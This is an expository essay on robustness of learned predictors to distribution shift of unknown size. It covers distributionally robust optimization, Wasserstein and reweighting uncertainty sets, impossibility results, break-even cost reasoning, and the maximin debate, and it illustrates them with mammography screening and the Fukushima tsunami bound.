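# Robustness to Distribution Shift When the Size of the Shift Cannot Be Specified

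## Distribution shift and the problem of its unknown size

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution that produced a learning system's training data and the one that produces the data it is used on. It can arise when the system is used in a different place from where its training examples were gathered, or years later, after the equipment, the people or their habits have changed. Many methods for handling distribution shift come with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee often holds only for shifts up to a certain size. Someone has to choose that size in advance, and often nobody knows what it should be.

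Google's mammography system gives each woman's X-ray images a cancer score, and a score above a set threshold means she should be recalled for more tests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a London study in which researchers set the threshold on images from around 2016. They then ran the system at 12 screening sites in the winter of 2023–24, without affecting anyone's care. When they checked after about two weeks, the system had flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service, where the first human reader recalled 3.8%. At the other service, the system flagged 12.3% and the first reader recalled 5.3%.

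The system could still tell cancers from normal breasts as well as before. Its AUC, the probability that a breast with cancer scores higher than one without, was 0.98 on both the old and new data. However, the threshold no longer worked on the new data. The team believes that newer scanners, more selective human readers and a different mix of cases all contributed.

### The basic terms

P is the training distribution, and Q is the target distribution, which the system faces in use. Both are distributions over pairs (X, Y), where X is the input (here, the images) and Y is the outcome (here, whether the woman has cancer). A predictor f takes X and returns a guess at Y. The loss measures how bad that guess is, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E_Q[loss(f)] is the average loss of f on cases drawn from Q.

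Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training data and does not account for distribution shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, expresses the loss under a new distribution Q as the loss under the training distribution P plus a second term for the change in distribution. Classical learning theory addresses how well a finite sample estimates the loss under P, but it does not address the second term.

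Under covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs (X) change but the relation between input and outcome (Y) does not. For example, more older women may attend screening, but a given image still indicates the same probability of cancer. Under Y|X shift, the relation itself changes, so the same image indicates a different probability of cancer. The two are easy to confuse when cancer becomes more common while tumours look the same as before. This is a Y|X shift, because the probability of cancer given a borderline image has risen along with the number of cases. Zhao warns that naming the shift doesn't guarantee that a method built for covariate shift will help, since it helps only if the relation between X and Y is actually stable.

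To protect against shift, one can specify the target distributions one is prepared to face. This collection is the uncertainty set, U. The worst-case risk of a predictor is its highest expected loss over all the distributions in U, and distributionally robust optimization (DRO) looks for the predictor whose worst case is least bad:

min_f  sup_{Q in U}  E_Q[loss(f)]

For each predictor f, DRO finds the highest average loss over the distributions Q in the set U, then chooses the f for which this worst-case loss is lowest. The "sup" in the formula, short for supremum, is the maximum, or the value the loss approaches if there is no maximum. U is often a ball of radius r, meaning every distribution within distance r of the training distribution. When r is zero, the ball contains only the training distribution and DRO becomes ERM. If r is too small, the real target may lie outside the ball, where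 the guarantee does not apply. A radius that is too large makes the predictor perform worse under ordinary conditions, because it guards against shifts that never happen.

### What "size" means

A radius means little until one knows what it measures, which is usually a distance between distributions. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q, so it is measured in the units of the data.

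Total variation and Wasserstein distance can give completely different sizes for the same shift, because total variation depends on how much probability differs and takes no account of where. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of the density 1 + sin(2πnx) on the interval from 0 to 1, which is a flat distribution with n ripples in it. As n grows, the ripples get finer and probability has less far to move to smooth them out, so the Wasserstein distance to the flat distribution, 1/(2πn), goes to zero. Total variation stays at 1/π, about 0.32. The Wasserstein distance can also be much the larger of the two. If every case starts at zero and one in a thousand moves to 1,000, total variation is 0.001 and the Wasserstein distance is 1. An appendix to *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) has a case where one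 distance rises as the other falls.

The size of a shift can also be expressed as a limit on reweighting, that is, on how many times as common any kind of case may become. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) search evaluation data for the fraction of cases on which a model does worst. Looking at the worst tenth amounts to letting any kind of case become up to ten times as common. Their method can also confine the change to one part of the process, such as how often doctors order a certain test, while the patient population stays fixed.

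But reweighting can only change the rates of things already in the data. Reweighting records from an emergency department cannot show how a model will do in intensive care, because some events there never occur in the emergency department. Measured by reweighting, any shift that introduces something new is infinitely large, even if the change is trivial. For example, if a thermometer that records in tenths of a degree picks up an offset of a hundredth, all its readings will be values absent from training, so the shift is infinite by this measure even though it is negligible in Wasserstein distance.

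Size can also mean the strength of an intervention, which changes one mechanism and leaves the others as they were. An experiment with a robot arm lets us compare this strength with total variation and reweighting. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) took a fixed model that predicts what the robot's camera will record after a movement, and attached to each prediction a range built to contain the truth 90% of the time. They then reweighted 192 recorded movements so that small movements dominated the data used to set the ranges and large ones dominated the test data. A single parameter set the strength of this reweighting. The robot's physics and the model never changed, so this is pure covariate shift. The reweighting column below follows from their formula, in which the largest ratio is e raised to twice the strength.

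| Strength of the intervention | Total variation | Largest reweighting | Ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1× | 90.2% |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 2.7× | 81.6% |
| 1 | 46.4% | 7.4× | 69.0% |
| 1.5 | 63.7% | 20.1× | 55.0% |

When the strength goes from 1 to 1.5, total variation rises by a bit more than a third and the largest reweighting nearly triples. All three measures correctly describe the same change. Here they rise together, and the damage rises with them, but this need not happen in general. *MapPFN* (2026), on predicting the effects of interventions in biology, cautions that the size of a distance need not indicate the strength of a causal effect.

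A large shift also does not have to increase a model's error. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tested two general-purpose forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on nine shifts in road-traffic data. Such models rescale each stretch of history by its own average and spread before they forecast. If every reading rises by a constant b, the forecast therefore rises by b too and the error does not change, but the Wasserstein distance is b, which can be arbitrarily large. In one of the three datasets, Chronos-2's error rose by 29% on weekends, which had the smallest measured shift, and fell by a third in off-peak hours, which had the largest.

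These measurements cover one domain and nine settings, and TimesFM's weekend loss of 8% could be due to chance. Bishi and colleagues also cite earlier work that found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and loss across separate datasets. The choice of how to measure harm also matters, because Chronos-2's error relative to the flow rose by 63% in those same off-peak hours, when there is little traffic. Still, the arithmetic about the constant b holds for any data, and it is enough to show that a distance between raw readings need not track the loss of interest.

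### What one may know about a coming shift

Distribution shift would be much less of a problem if we knew Q exactly. When Mittal and Gupta corrected their ranges with the true reweighting, 91.0% of the ranges contained the truth even under the strongest tilt. A reweighting learned from target inputs, without any outcomes, did about as well. Usually, though, we know Q only partially. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) classify cases by whether we know the size of the shift, its direction or neither.

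Someone might know the size of a shift from experience without knowing its direction. For example, past moves between hospitals could suggest how far the next hospital will lie from the old ones, but not which features will differ. A ball suits this case well because it covers every direction equally and its radius can be set to the known size.

A firm may know that demand will rise, but not by how much, when it has to stock its warehouses. Any radius it chooses is then a guess at the size of the shift. Li and colleagues find that if the guess is far enough below the actual size, a method that starts from a tolerable level of loss can do better than one that starts from a radius.

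Sometimes the analyst knows a fact or two about the target distribution Q. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, consider heart-disease data with too many elderly men in it. The analyst cannot sample the general population but knows that its average age is between 40 and 45. They take the distribution closest to the training distribution among those that fit this fact, then draw a ball around it to allow for the limited sample. This is a principled guess at Q, but it will miss any other differences in the population that its average age does not reflect.

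Li and colleagues do not compare methods because, knowing neither the size nor the direction of the shift, they have no principled way to set the radius. The mammography study is an intermediate case. The older images already included some from a newer scanner model, on which the system's recall rate was 10.9%, compared with 6.3% on the previous model. Those images could therefore reveal the direction of part of the drift, but not the size of the whole drift.

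### Why nobody can guarantee an answer under every shift

Sutter and colleagues call learning under an arbitrary and unknown shift "hopeless" in general. They state this in passing and do not prove it, but Zhao gives a short proof.

Suppose a task has two possible answers, yes and no, and each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1. Let A be a set of inputs that never occur in training, such as scans from a machine that does not exist yet. Suppose also that there are two possible worlds, each with its own labelling rule that stays the same between training and use. The two rules assign the same answer to every input outside A and opposite answers to every input in A.

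Training data look the same in both worlds because no training input falls in A. The learner therefore produces the same predictor f in both, regardless of the algorithm or the amount of data. Suppose the target distribution falls entirely inside A. For each input there, f predicts yes or no, and that prediction is right in one world and wrong in the other. The error rates of f in the two worlds then add up to 1, so in at least one world f is wrong at least half the time. Unlabeled target inputs would not help, because they also look the same in both worlds.

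The problem is worse if Q is unrestricted, because Q can then put all its probability on a single input in A, where f is wrong every time in one of the two worlds. The worst-case risk is therefore 1 for every predictor that gives fixed answers, and the DRO formula ranks the most carefully trained model no higher than one that always answers no. Tossing a coin for each answer lowers the worst-case risk to one half, and no method can guarantee a lower one. A predictor that must always answer therefore cannot provide unlimited protection, however harmful a failure would be.

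The argument does not depend on inputs being wholly absent from training. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that if a classifier makes even one mistake, an adversary can find it and repeat it, so that the target distribution consists almost entirely of that mistake. A similar problem can arise without an adversary. A model trained on lung scans taken before 2019 could meet a cluster of COVID cases, each of which looks normal enough on its own.

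Another hope is that the trouble comes only from large shifts. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, have a counterexample that needs only evenly spaced points on a line. The training inputs sit at the odd positions and all have the label 0; the target inputs sit at the even positions and all have the label 1. The predictors on offer are cut-offs, which answer 1 to the left of some point and 0 to the right. Covariate shift holds, if only because no input occurs in both sets. As the points crowd together, the two sets become almost indistinguishable by the distance the researchers use, which compares the share of points in each interval. Yet the best cut-off for the training data is wrong on nearly every target case. (Total variation, for what it's worth, is at its maximum of 1 throughout.)

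Their theorems extend this to every algorithm that has no labelled target examples. Such an algorithm can fail when covariate shift holds and the input distributions are close, or when covariate shift holds and some predictor does well on both distributions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) restates the results as showing that the error can exceed one half with probability greater than one half.

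The distances in these theorems compare only inputs, but a bound on the distance between joint distributions of inputs and outcomes can still be useful. If their total variation distance is at most 0.05, the error rate cannot rise by more than five percentage points. Knowing that 0.05 is right, however, requires outcomes from the target or some other source of knowledge about it.

The proof shows that training data alone cannot guarantee success on scans from the new machine, though a model may still do well on them. Most of the worlds in an unrestricted set are absurd, and Zhao considers the main task to be specifying a family of plausible ones.

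### What can stand in for a bound

Knowing which mechanisms will change is one substitute for knowing the size of the shift. If only doctors' habits in ordering tests will differ, we need not consider other kinds of shift, and a predictor whose relation to the outcome does not depend on those habits may hold up however much the habits change.

Another option is to specify a required performance level instead of a radius. In the approach that Li and colleagues compare with DRO, one chooses an acceptable loss under familiar conditions. The loss may then exceed that level by at most a constant multiple of the distance from those conditions, and one makes that constant as small as possible. The proof still applies, because at large enough distances the bound is too loose to be useful.

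The proof requires an answer on every input in A. A system that can abstain, meaning decline to answer and hand the case to a person or a fallback, does not have to meet that requirement. Goldwasser and colleagues note that if all the training data sit at one point, a system can keep errors few on arbitrary inputs only by abstaining. A system that always abstains makes no errors but is useless, so the number of abstentions matters as much as the number of errors.

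Finally, a system may receive help or feedback while in use. A few labels from inside A would distinguish the two worlds. Weaker signals can also be useful. When Kelly and colleagues reviewed their first two weeks, they had recall rates but no cancer outcomes yet, and they used the recall rates to reset the threshold. They aimed to keep the system's recall rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's, which was 4.7% at both services. The system's rate fell to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other, so at the second service a correction fitted to fresh local data still missed the target by more than three points.

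## The argument from the cost of failure

If nobody can say how large a shift will be, one response is to demand protection against shifts of every size, as Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) argue in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*. They point out that a method that protects against shifts up to a magnitude chosen in training guarantees nothing beyond it. Where preventing failures is crucial, they conclude, "we require unbounded invariance to perturbations". A predictor is invariant to a change if its relation to the outcome stays the same however large the change is.

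Their example is a tool that diagnoses lung cancer based on whether a patient has chest pain and whether they take aspirin. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart disease. The records do not show who smokes, so an ordinary model learns to treat aspirin as a sign of cancer. But prescribing policies differ between hospitals, and the modeller does not know which policies will apply where the tool is used.

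As a made-up example, suppose half of all patients smoke, and 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer. The training hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. Leaving chest pain aside, 8.2% of the patients on aspirin have cancer, compared with 2.8% of the others. At a hospital that gives aspirin to 20% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers, the two figures swap, so the model ranks patients in the wrong order. Subbaswamy and colleagues propose a method called graph surgery, which builds a predictor that does not depend on the prescribing policy.

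The argument has four premises. The first is that a guarantee for shifts within some radius does not cover larger shifts. The second is that nobody can pick a radius that is sure to be large enough. The third is that some predictor keeps working however large the shift is. The fourth is that failures do so much harm that preventing them justifies a loss of accuracy in ordinary use.

### What a bounded method offers beyond its radius

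The worst-case guarantee of DRO does end at the edge of the uncertainty set. However, Li and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that continues past the edge. It assumes that the loss changes by at most L for each unit of Wasserstein distance. Let d be the distance from the training distribution to the target. Leaving out terms that do not depend on the radius r, their upper bounds on the excess loss in the target environment are:

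ordinary training: L × d

DRO, when d is larger than r: L × (d − r) + C(r)

C(r) is a penalty that grows with the radius r. If the target lies at distance d = 7, the bound for ordinary training is 7L, and the bound for DRO with a radius of 5 is 2L + C(5). The protection therefore weakens gradually beyond the radius, and both bounds grow without limit as d increases.

Training with a radius smaller than the actual shift can also help in practice. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) trains several agents to coordinate in a simulated game, then changes the rules that link their actions to results. Under a shift of 0.4, agents trained with no radius earned an average return of 0.037, compared with 0.214 for a radius of 0.1 and 0.254 for a radius of 0.2. The evidence is limited to one game with three training runs per setting, and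 the gain came without a guarantee because the shift was larger than those radii cover. Still, the premise that a bounded method is worth nothing beyond its radius is too strong.

### Unlimited in size, limited in kind

No predictor can be robust to every possible shift, as the proof in the previous section shows. Subbaswamy and colleagues instead mark, on a causal diagram, the mechanisms they expect to change, and their predictor is invariant to changes of any strength in those mechanisms. This invariance isn't guaranteed if something else changes, for instance if a new painkiller alters how often lung cancer leads to chest pain. Someone must therefore still specify in advance which mechanisms may change, though this may be easier than specifying the size of the shift.

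Guarding against shifts of any size can also be less extreme than it sounds. In the aspirin example, a prescribing policy consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, the share of smokers who get aspirin and the share of non-smokers who do. The worst policy for the model gives aspirin to every non-smoker and to no smokers. The model then assigns a risk of 8.2% to people whose risk is 1%, and a risk of 2.8% to people whose risk is 10%. Since no change in prescribing can do worse than this, one can guard against all policies without preparing for anything absurd. An offset in a sensor has no such natural limit.

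An invariant model can still be inaccurate, though. A model that gives every patient the average risk of 5.5% does not depend on the prescribing policy, but it cannot tell patients apart. In a simulation by Subbaswamy and colleagues, a rival method likewise predicted only the overall average, because no set of recorded features had a stable relation to the outcome.

A fitted model may also miss the invariant relation. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) simulates an outcome that follows a curve as its cause increases, then fits a straight line to it. A predictor that uses only the cause should be unaffected by changes in how often each value of the cause occurs, but the line's error rose as the shift grew because the line was the wrong shape.

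### The break-even probability

Suppose an invariant predictor exists and works. Whether to use it depends on its price. Let a protected system cost 1 unit more per case than an unprotected one. If a shift goes past the unprotected system's breaking point, each case costs K units. When the probability of such a shift is p, going unprotected has an expected cost of pK per case, so protection pays when

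pK > 1, which means p > 1/K.

For K = 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%, so even a very unlikely shift can justify the protection. This makes the argument from the cost of failure persuasive.

The calculation assumes that every case fails after the shift and that nobody notices. If only one case in 20 fails, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 2%. If a system runs for a year and its staff catch a failure within two weeks, about as long as it took in the London mammography study, the failure affects at most 1/26 of the year's cases, which raises the threshold to 2.6% even if all of those cases fail. With both corrections, the threshold is 52%, so protection is worthwhile only if the shift is more likely than not.

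The probability p that the size of the shift exceeds the breaking point is as unknown as the size itself. Anyone who could state p reliably would also know a good deal about what radius to choose. Estimating p from experience is difficult because all the cases at one hospital share the same shift, so each deployment counts as only one observation. To rule out a p of 0.1% with 95% confidence, one would need about 3,000 independent deployments in a row without a failure, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 5%. Those deployments would also have to resemble future ones, which distribution shift puts in doubt.

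A rough idea of p is sometimes enough. If all plausible estimates lie between 1% and 10%, protection is worthwhile at K = 1,000. If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, a simple average tends to favour protection. For example, giving equal weight to 0.01% and 1% produces an average of 0.505%, about five times the threshold, and almost all of that comes from the higher estimate. The decision then depends on how much weight the higher estimate deserves, and there may be no data to settle that.

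### When the expected loss is infinite

So far K has been a fixed number, but the loss can also grow with the shift. For example, a linear predictor might multiply a sensor reading by a coefficient. If the reading shifts by t while the outcome stays the same, the prediction moves in proportion to t, and the squared error grows with t².

Suppose the loss is t² and the size of the shift, T, is at least 1. Suppose also that the probability of a shift larger than t falls as t^(−a), so that a smaller a makes large shifts more common. The expected loss is

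E[T²] = 1 + ∫ 2t × P(T > t) dt = 1 + 2 ∫ t^(1−a) dt,

with both integrals running from 1 to infinity. The 2t is the rate at which the loss grows at size t, and the formula weights it by the chance that the shift gets that far. If a is greater than 2, the total is a/(a − 2). If a is 2 or less, the integral grows without limit and the expected loss is infinite. At exactly 2 the integral is a logarithm, which grows slowly but never stops.

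| a | Chance that the shift exceeds 10 | Expected loss | Expected loss if no loss can exceed 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 3 | 2.9 |
| 2.5 | 0.3% | 5 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 1% | infinite | 7.9 |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | infinite | 19.5 |
| 1 | 10% | infinite | 62.2 |

When the expected loss is infinite, protection against it justifies any finite sacrifice. Increasing the radius r within which a method keeps the loss low does not help, because if the loss grows as (t − r)² beyond r, the expected loss is still infinite for every r. Under these assumptions, Subbaswamy and colleagues are right that only unlimited protection is enough.

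The last column shows how much the result depends on the loss having no ceiling. Squared error is unbounded, but the harm a system can do to its patients is limited. With a ceiling of 1,000, the expected loss at a = 2 is only 7.9, so the loss incurred by a protected system matters again. A protected system with a constant loss of 5 would be better at a = 2 but worse at a = 2.5. Past data would rarely be enough to distinguish these two cases. The probability that twenty earlier deployments would include no shift above 10 is 82% at a = 2 and 94% at a = 2.5.

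### Unlikely shifts and the price of guarding against them

Singh and colleagues object that unlimited shifts are unlikely in practice and that guarding against them makes models too conservative. For example, the ages of diabetic patients may differ between a large city hospital and a small rural one, but only within limits. Singh and colleagues propose naming the variables that will shift, as in the causal approach, and also limiting how far those variables can shift. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) makes the related point that if interventions are bounded, methods built for arbitrary ones are not necessarily the best, and ordinary training may do better for small enough shifts.

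Even an unlikely shift can have a probability above the threshold 1/K, since that threshold can be very low. The proposed limit also reintroduces the problem of choosing a radius. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the level of robustness is hard. In one simulation, they tuned every method separately for each test environment, which they note is impossible in practice. In another, they fixed the level in advance. Their method did well under moderate shifts, but a more conservative one beat it under large shifts.

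A more serious objection is that robustness can worsen performance in everyday use, which can itself cause deaths. Suppose the protected version of a cancer-screening system misses 10 more cancers per 100,000 women in ordinary use than the unprotected version, but the unprotected version would miss 300 more after a bad shift. Protection saves lives on average only if the probability of the shift exceeds 10/300, or 3.3%. High stakes do not make K large when protection also does serious harm. Here both harms are missed cancers, so K is just 30, however terrible a missed cancer is.

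Driving has a similar problem. In tests reported in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), protecting against a shift from straight driving to turning increased the radius of a safety zone from 20 metres to between 30 and 37. A car that has to keep this larger zone clear may brake more often, which has its own risks.

Supporters of stable predictors recognise this trade-off. In simulations by Subbaswamy and colleagues, ordinary regression outperformed the stable methods when conditions were close to those in training. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) concludes that how much stability is desirable depends on how concerned we are about large shifts. The break-even calculation supports this conclusion, which is more modest than the claim that safety-critical applications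 require unlimited invariance.

### Choosing by the worst case

Minimizing worst-case risk ignores how likely each distribution in the uncertainty set is. The statistician Abraham Wald set out this kind of rule in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Philosophers and economists call the rule maximin, because it picks the option whose minimum outcome is best. The philosopher John Rawls used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue that people who did not know their own place in society would judge its institutions by how the worst-off person fares.

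The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin leads to absurd choices, such as never crossing a street. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin selects the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is.

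For the break-even calculation, let the dull job be worth 0, the excellent job 1 and death −K. The flight is then the better bet if the probability of a crash is below 1/(K + 1), which is almost the same threshold as before. Under maximin, we would reject the flight even if that probability were one in a trillion, and accept it only if it were exactly zero. Harsanyi considers it extremely irrational to let a possibility decide everything no matter how improbable it is.

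He accepts that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when it does about as well as maximizing expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If he is right, unlimited protection is justified if and only if p is above the threshold, and the worst case should get no weight beyond its probability.

The obvious reply is that air travellers can look up how often planes crash, while nobody has such a figure for the next distribution shift. Treating all sizes of shift as equally likely, following a principle that goes back to Laplace, does not solve this problem. Probability cannot be spread evenly over a range with no upper limit, and adding a limit amounts to choosing a radius. The probabilities also depend on the scale used to measure the shift. If the size is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, it exceeds 5 half the time,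 but if its square is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the size exceeds 5 three quarters of the time.

*The Harsanyi-Rawls debate*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for maximin on the practical grounds that it is simple to compute, easy for people to converge on, and consistent with social norms that demand prudence from those who decide for others. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system decides for its patients, but a less accurate system would harm some of them in ordinary use, so prudence does not clearly favour the protected system. Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing maximin*, finds Rawls's arguments inadequate to show that maximin is the only rational approach, even in the setting Rawls had in mind.

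A compromise is to apply the worst case to p alone. We would choose a range of plausible probabilities and add protection if the top of the range exceeds 1/K. This keeps some of the prudence and still lets us dismiss a sufficiently remote possibility, but it requires a defensible upper limit on p.

### A bound that was too low

The design of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan set a bound of this kind on the height of a tsunami. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2015) traces the history of that bound. In 1966 the design height was 3.122 metres, based on a wave that a Chilean earthquake had sent to a nearby port six years earlier. The plant's owner, TEPCO, raised its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011, the tsunami reached 13.1 metres and the floodwater 15.5 metres, while the main buildings of the worst-hit units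 stood on ground at 10 metres.

In 2006 TEPCO also presented a trial calculation of the probability, in which waves above 10 metres occurred between once in 100,000 years and once in a million years. Over 40 years of operation, the probability is at most 0.04%, too low to justify protection if K is 1,000. TEPCO did not treat this as the real frequency, and a single flood cannot prove it wrong. But in 2008 another trial calculation, which assumed that a large earthquake could occur off the Fukushima coast, gave wave heights of up to 15.7 metres at the site. The probability was evidently at least as hard to estimate as the height.

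Protection up to a higher but finite bound might have been enough to prevent the Fukushima accident. In *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that the plant's designers grossly underestimated the earthquake they needed to prepare for. A higher bound worked at the Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres to the north. Its main ground level was 14.8 metres, only a metre above the 13.8 metres the tsunami reached there, and its operating reactors shut down safely.

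Fukushima also shows that damage can rise sharply just past a bound. An expert mission that the IAEA (2011) sent to Japan noted that equipment can fail all at once when water gets past the defences, so flood damage is generally not incremental. The mission called these "cliff edge effects". Li and colleagues' guarantee would help little here, because it relies on the loss changing gradually with distance.

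Nuclear engineers use defence in depth, a series of independent layers of protection, so that if one fails the next can still work. The IAEA lists five, from preventing faults in normal operation to limiting the harm from a release of radiation. A later layer can help even when an earlier one was designed around a wrong bound on the hazard, provided the same event does not disable both. For a learned system, one such layer could be a fallback that does not rely on the same inputs or assumptions as the model.

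At Fukushima the layers were not independent enough. Twelve emergency diesel generators started after the earthquake, and the flood disabled 11 of them. Six of those 11 were not flooded, but two failed because their switchboards were in a flooded basement, and four failed because they lost their seawater cooling. The twelfth was air-cooled, and neither it nor its switchgear flooded. It powered Units 5 and 6, and the IAEA largely credits it with preventing damage to their reactor cores.

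## Proofs for shifts inside a chosen radius

If the target distribution lies within a chosen bound, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) can guarantee a limit on the loss. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so later work turned to sets of distributions near the recorded data. Many formulations now exist, and *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library with 14 of them.

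Two kinds of uncertainty set are especially common. A Wasserstein ball allows the cases themselves to change, as when a new scanner makes every image slightly darker. A reweighting set allows only the frequencies of the cases to change.

### Wasserstein balls

In symbols, the Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved under the cheapest transport plan π, which records how much probability goes from each point z to each point z′:

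W(P, Q) = min_π ∫ |z − z′| dπ(z, z′)

The radius r of a Wasserstein ball limits this average distance, so *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) describes r as a transportation budget.

Finding the worst case in the ball looks like a search over infinitely many distributions. The dual form replaces it with a search over a single number, λ:

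sup_{W(P,Q) ≤ r} E_Q[loss] = min_{λ ≥ 0} { λr + E_P[ sup_{z′} ( loss(z′) − λ|z − z′| ) ] }

Here λ is the penalty per unit of movement. For each case z, one looks for the point z′ that maximizes the loss minus the penalty for moving there from z. *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) gives conditions under which the two sides are equal. The loss must have a finite average under P, and where it jumps, it must take the higher value.

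Now suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that L is its greatest steepness. At a price of λ = L, moving a case never raises its loss by more than the move costs. The best z′ is then z itself, and the dual form gives

worst-case risk ≤ E_P[loss] + r × L.

The two sides are equal if the loss is convex, meaning that it never gets less steep as it rises, and if z can take any value. With a penalty below L per unit of distance, moving some case far enough would then make its loss minus its penalty arbitrarily large, so no lower penalty can give a smaller total.

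For example, suppose a forecast has an average absolute error of 2. Absolute error has a steepness of 1, so with a radius of 0.5 the worst-case risk is 2.5. Increasing every error by 0.5 would reach it, and so would increasing one error in a thousand by 500. Both changes average 0.5 per case, so the ball protects against either a small change to every case or a huge change to a few.

If the data have limits, such as a test score between 0 and 100, the formula is still an upper bound, but the worst case may be lower. For squared error on data without limits on their values, no finite L exists. Moving one case in n by a distance of nr uses a budget of r and adds roughly nr² to the average loss. This grows without limit as n increases, so the worst-case risk is infinite however small the radius. A version of the distance that averages squared movements avoids this problem.

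The formula also connects DRO to the familiar technique of penalizing large weights. Suppose a predictor multiplies the input X by a weight w, and only the inputs shift. The absolute error |Y − wX| then has steepness |w|, so DRO minimizes the average error plus r|w|. Engineers already add such penalties to stop models from fitting noise, and Kuhn and colleagues note that the link to robustness helps explain why they work.

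### Reweighting sets

A reweighting set contains every distribution in which no kind of case is more than 1/α times as common as in training, where α is a share between 0 and 1. To find the worst one, start with the cases that have the highest loss and make each of them 1/α times as common. The probabilities must add up to 1, so they run out once the worst-off share α of the training cases has been covered. All other cases get a probability of zero. The worst-case risk is therefore the average loss of the worst-off share α, which financial analysts call conditional value-at-risk. It too has a dual form with a single unknown, c:

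worst-case risk = min_c { c + (1/α) × E_P[max(loss − c, 0)] }

The best c is the loss at the edge of the worst-off share.

Suppose model A has a loss of 1 on nine cases in ten and 10 on the tenth, while model B has a loss of 3 on every case. Under ordinary conditions A is better, with an average loss of 1.9. If α is at least 0.1, the worst-off share contains all of A's hard cases, and easy cases make up the rest. A's worst-case risk is then

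(0.1 × 10 + (α − 0.1) × 1) / α = 1 + 0.9/α.

This equals B's loss of 3 when α = 0.45, and B is the better choice for any smaller α.

| α | How many times as common a case may become | A's worst-case risk | B's worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 2.2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 3 |

B is better if hard cases rise from 10% to more than 22.2% of the target distribution, so choosing α amounts to judging whether their share could more than double. If the share stays at 10%, choosing B for its robustness raises the average loss by 1.1 per case.

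### What happens as the set grows

A's worst-case risk stops rising at 10, because reweighting the training distribution cannot produce a loss that never occurs in it. With 1,000 recorded cases, any α below 0.001 makes the worst-case risk equal to the loss on the single worst record. DRO then picks the predictor with the lowest loss on its worst record, and that record could be a typing error. Even this extreme set does not cover a scanner whose images are absent from the data.

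A set of reweightings of a finite sample usually doesn't contain even the training distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, make this point about sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of reweighting. If a measurement varies continuously, the training distribution gives zero probability to any exact value, but every distribution in the set gives some probability to each recorded value. The set therefore contains the training distribution with probability zero, however large its radius.

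A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that put probability on values nobody has recorded. If all possible cases lie within a distance D of each other, a ball of radius D includes every distribution over them. The proof in the first section then applies, so every deterministic predictor has a worst-case risk of 1 when inputs absent from training are possible and each wrong answer has a loss of 1.

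Long before that, the best decision may stop depending on the data. Take the predictor wX again, and suppose that Y is exactly 2X and that the average size of X is m. For w between 0 and 2, DRO minimizes

(2 − w)m + rw = 2m + w(r − m).

If r is below m, the minimum is at w = 2, the same answer as ordinary training. If r is above m, the minimum is at w = 0, and the prediction does not depend on the input. No radius in this example gives a moderately cautious predictor.

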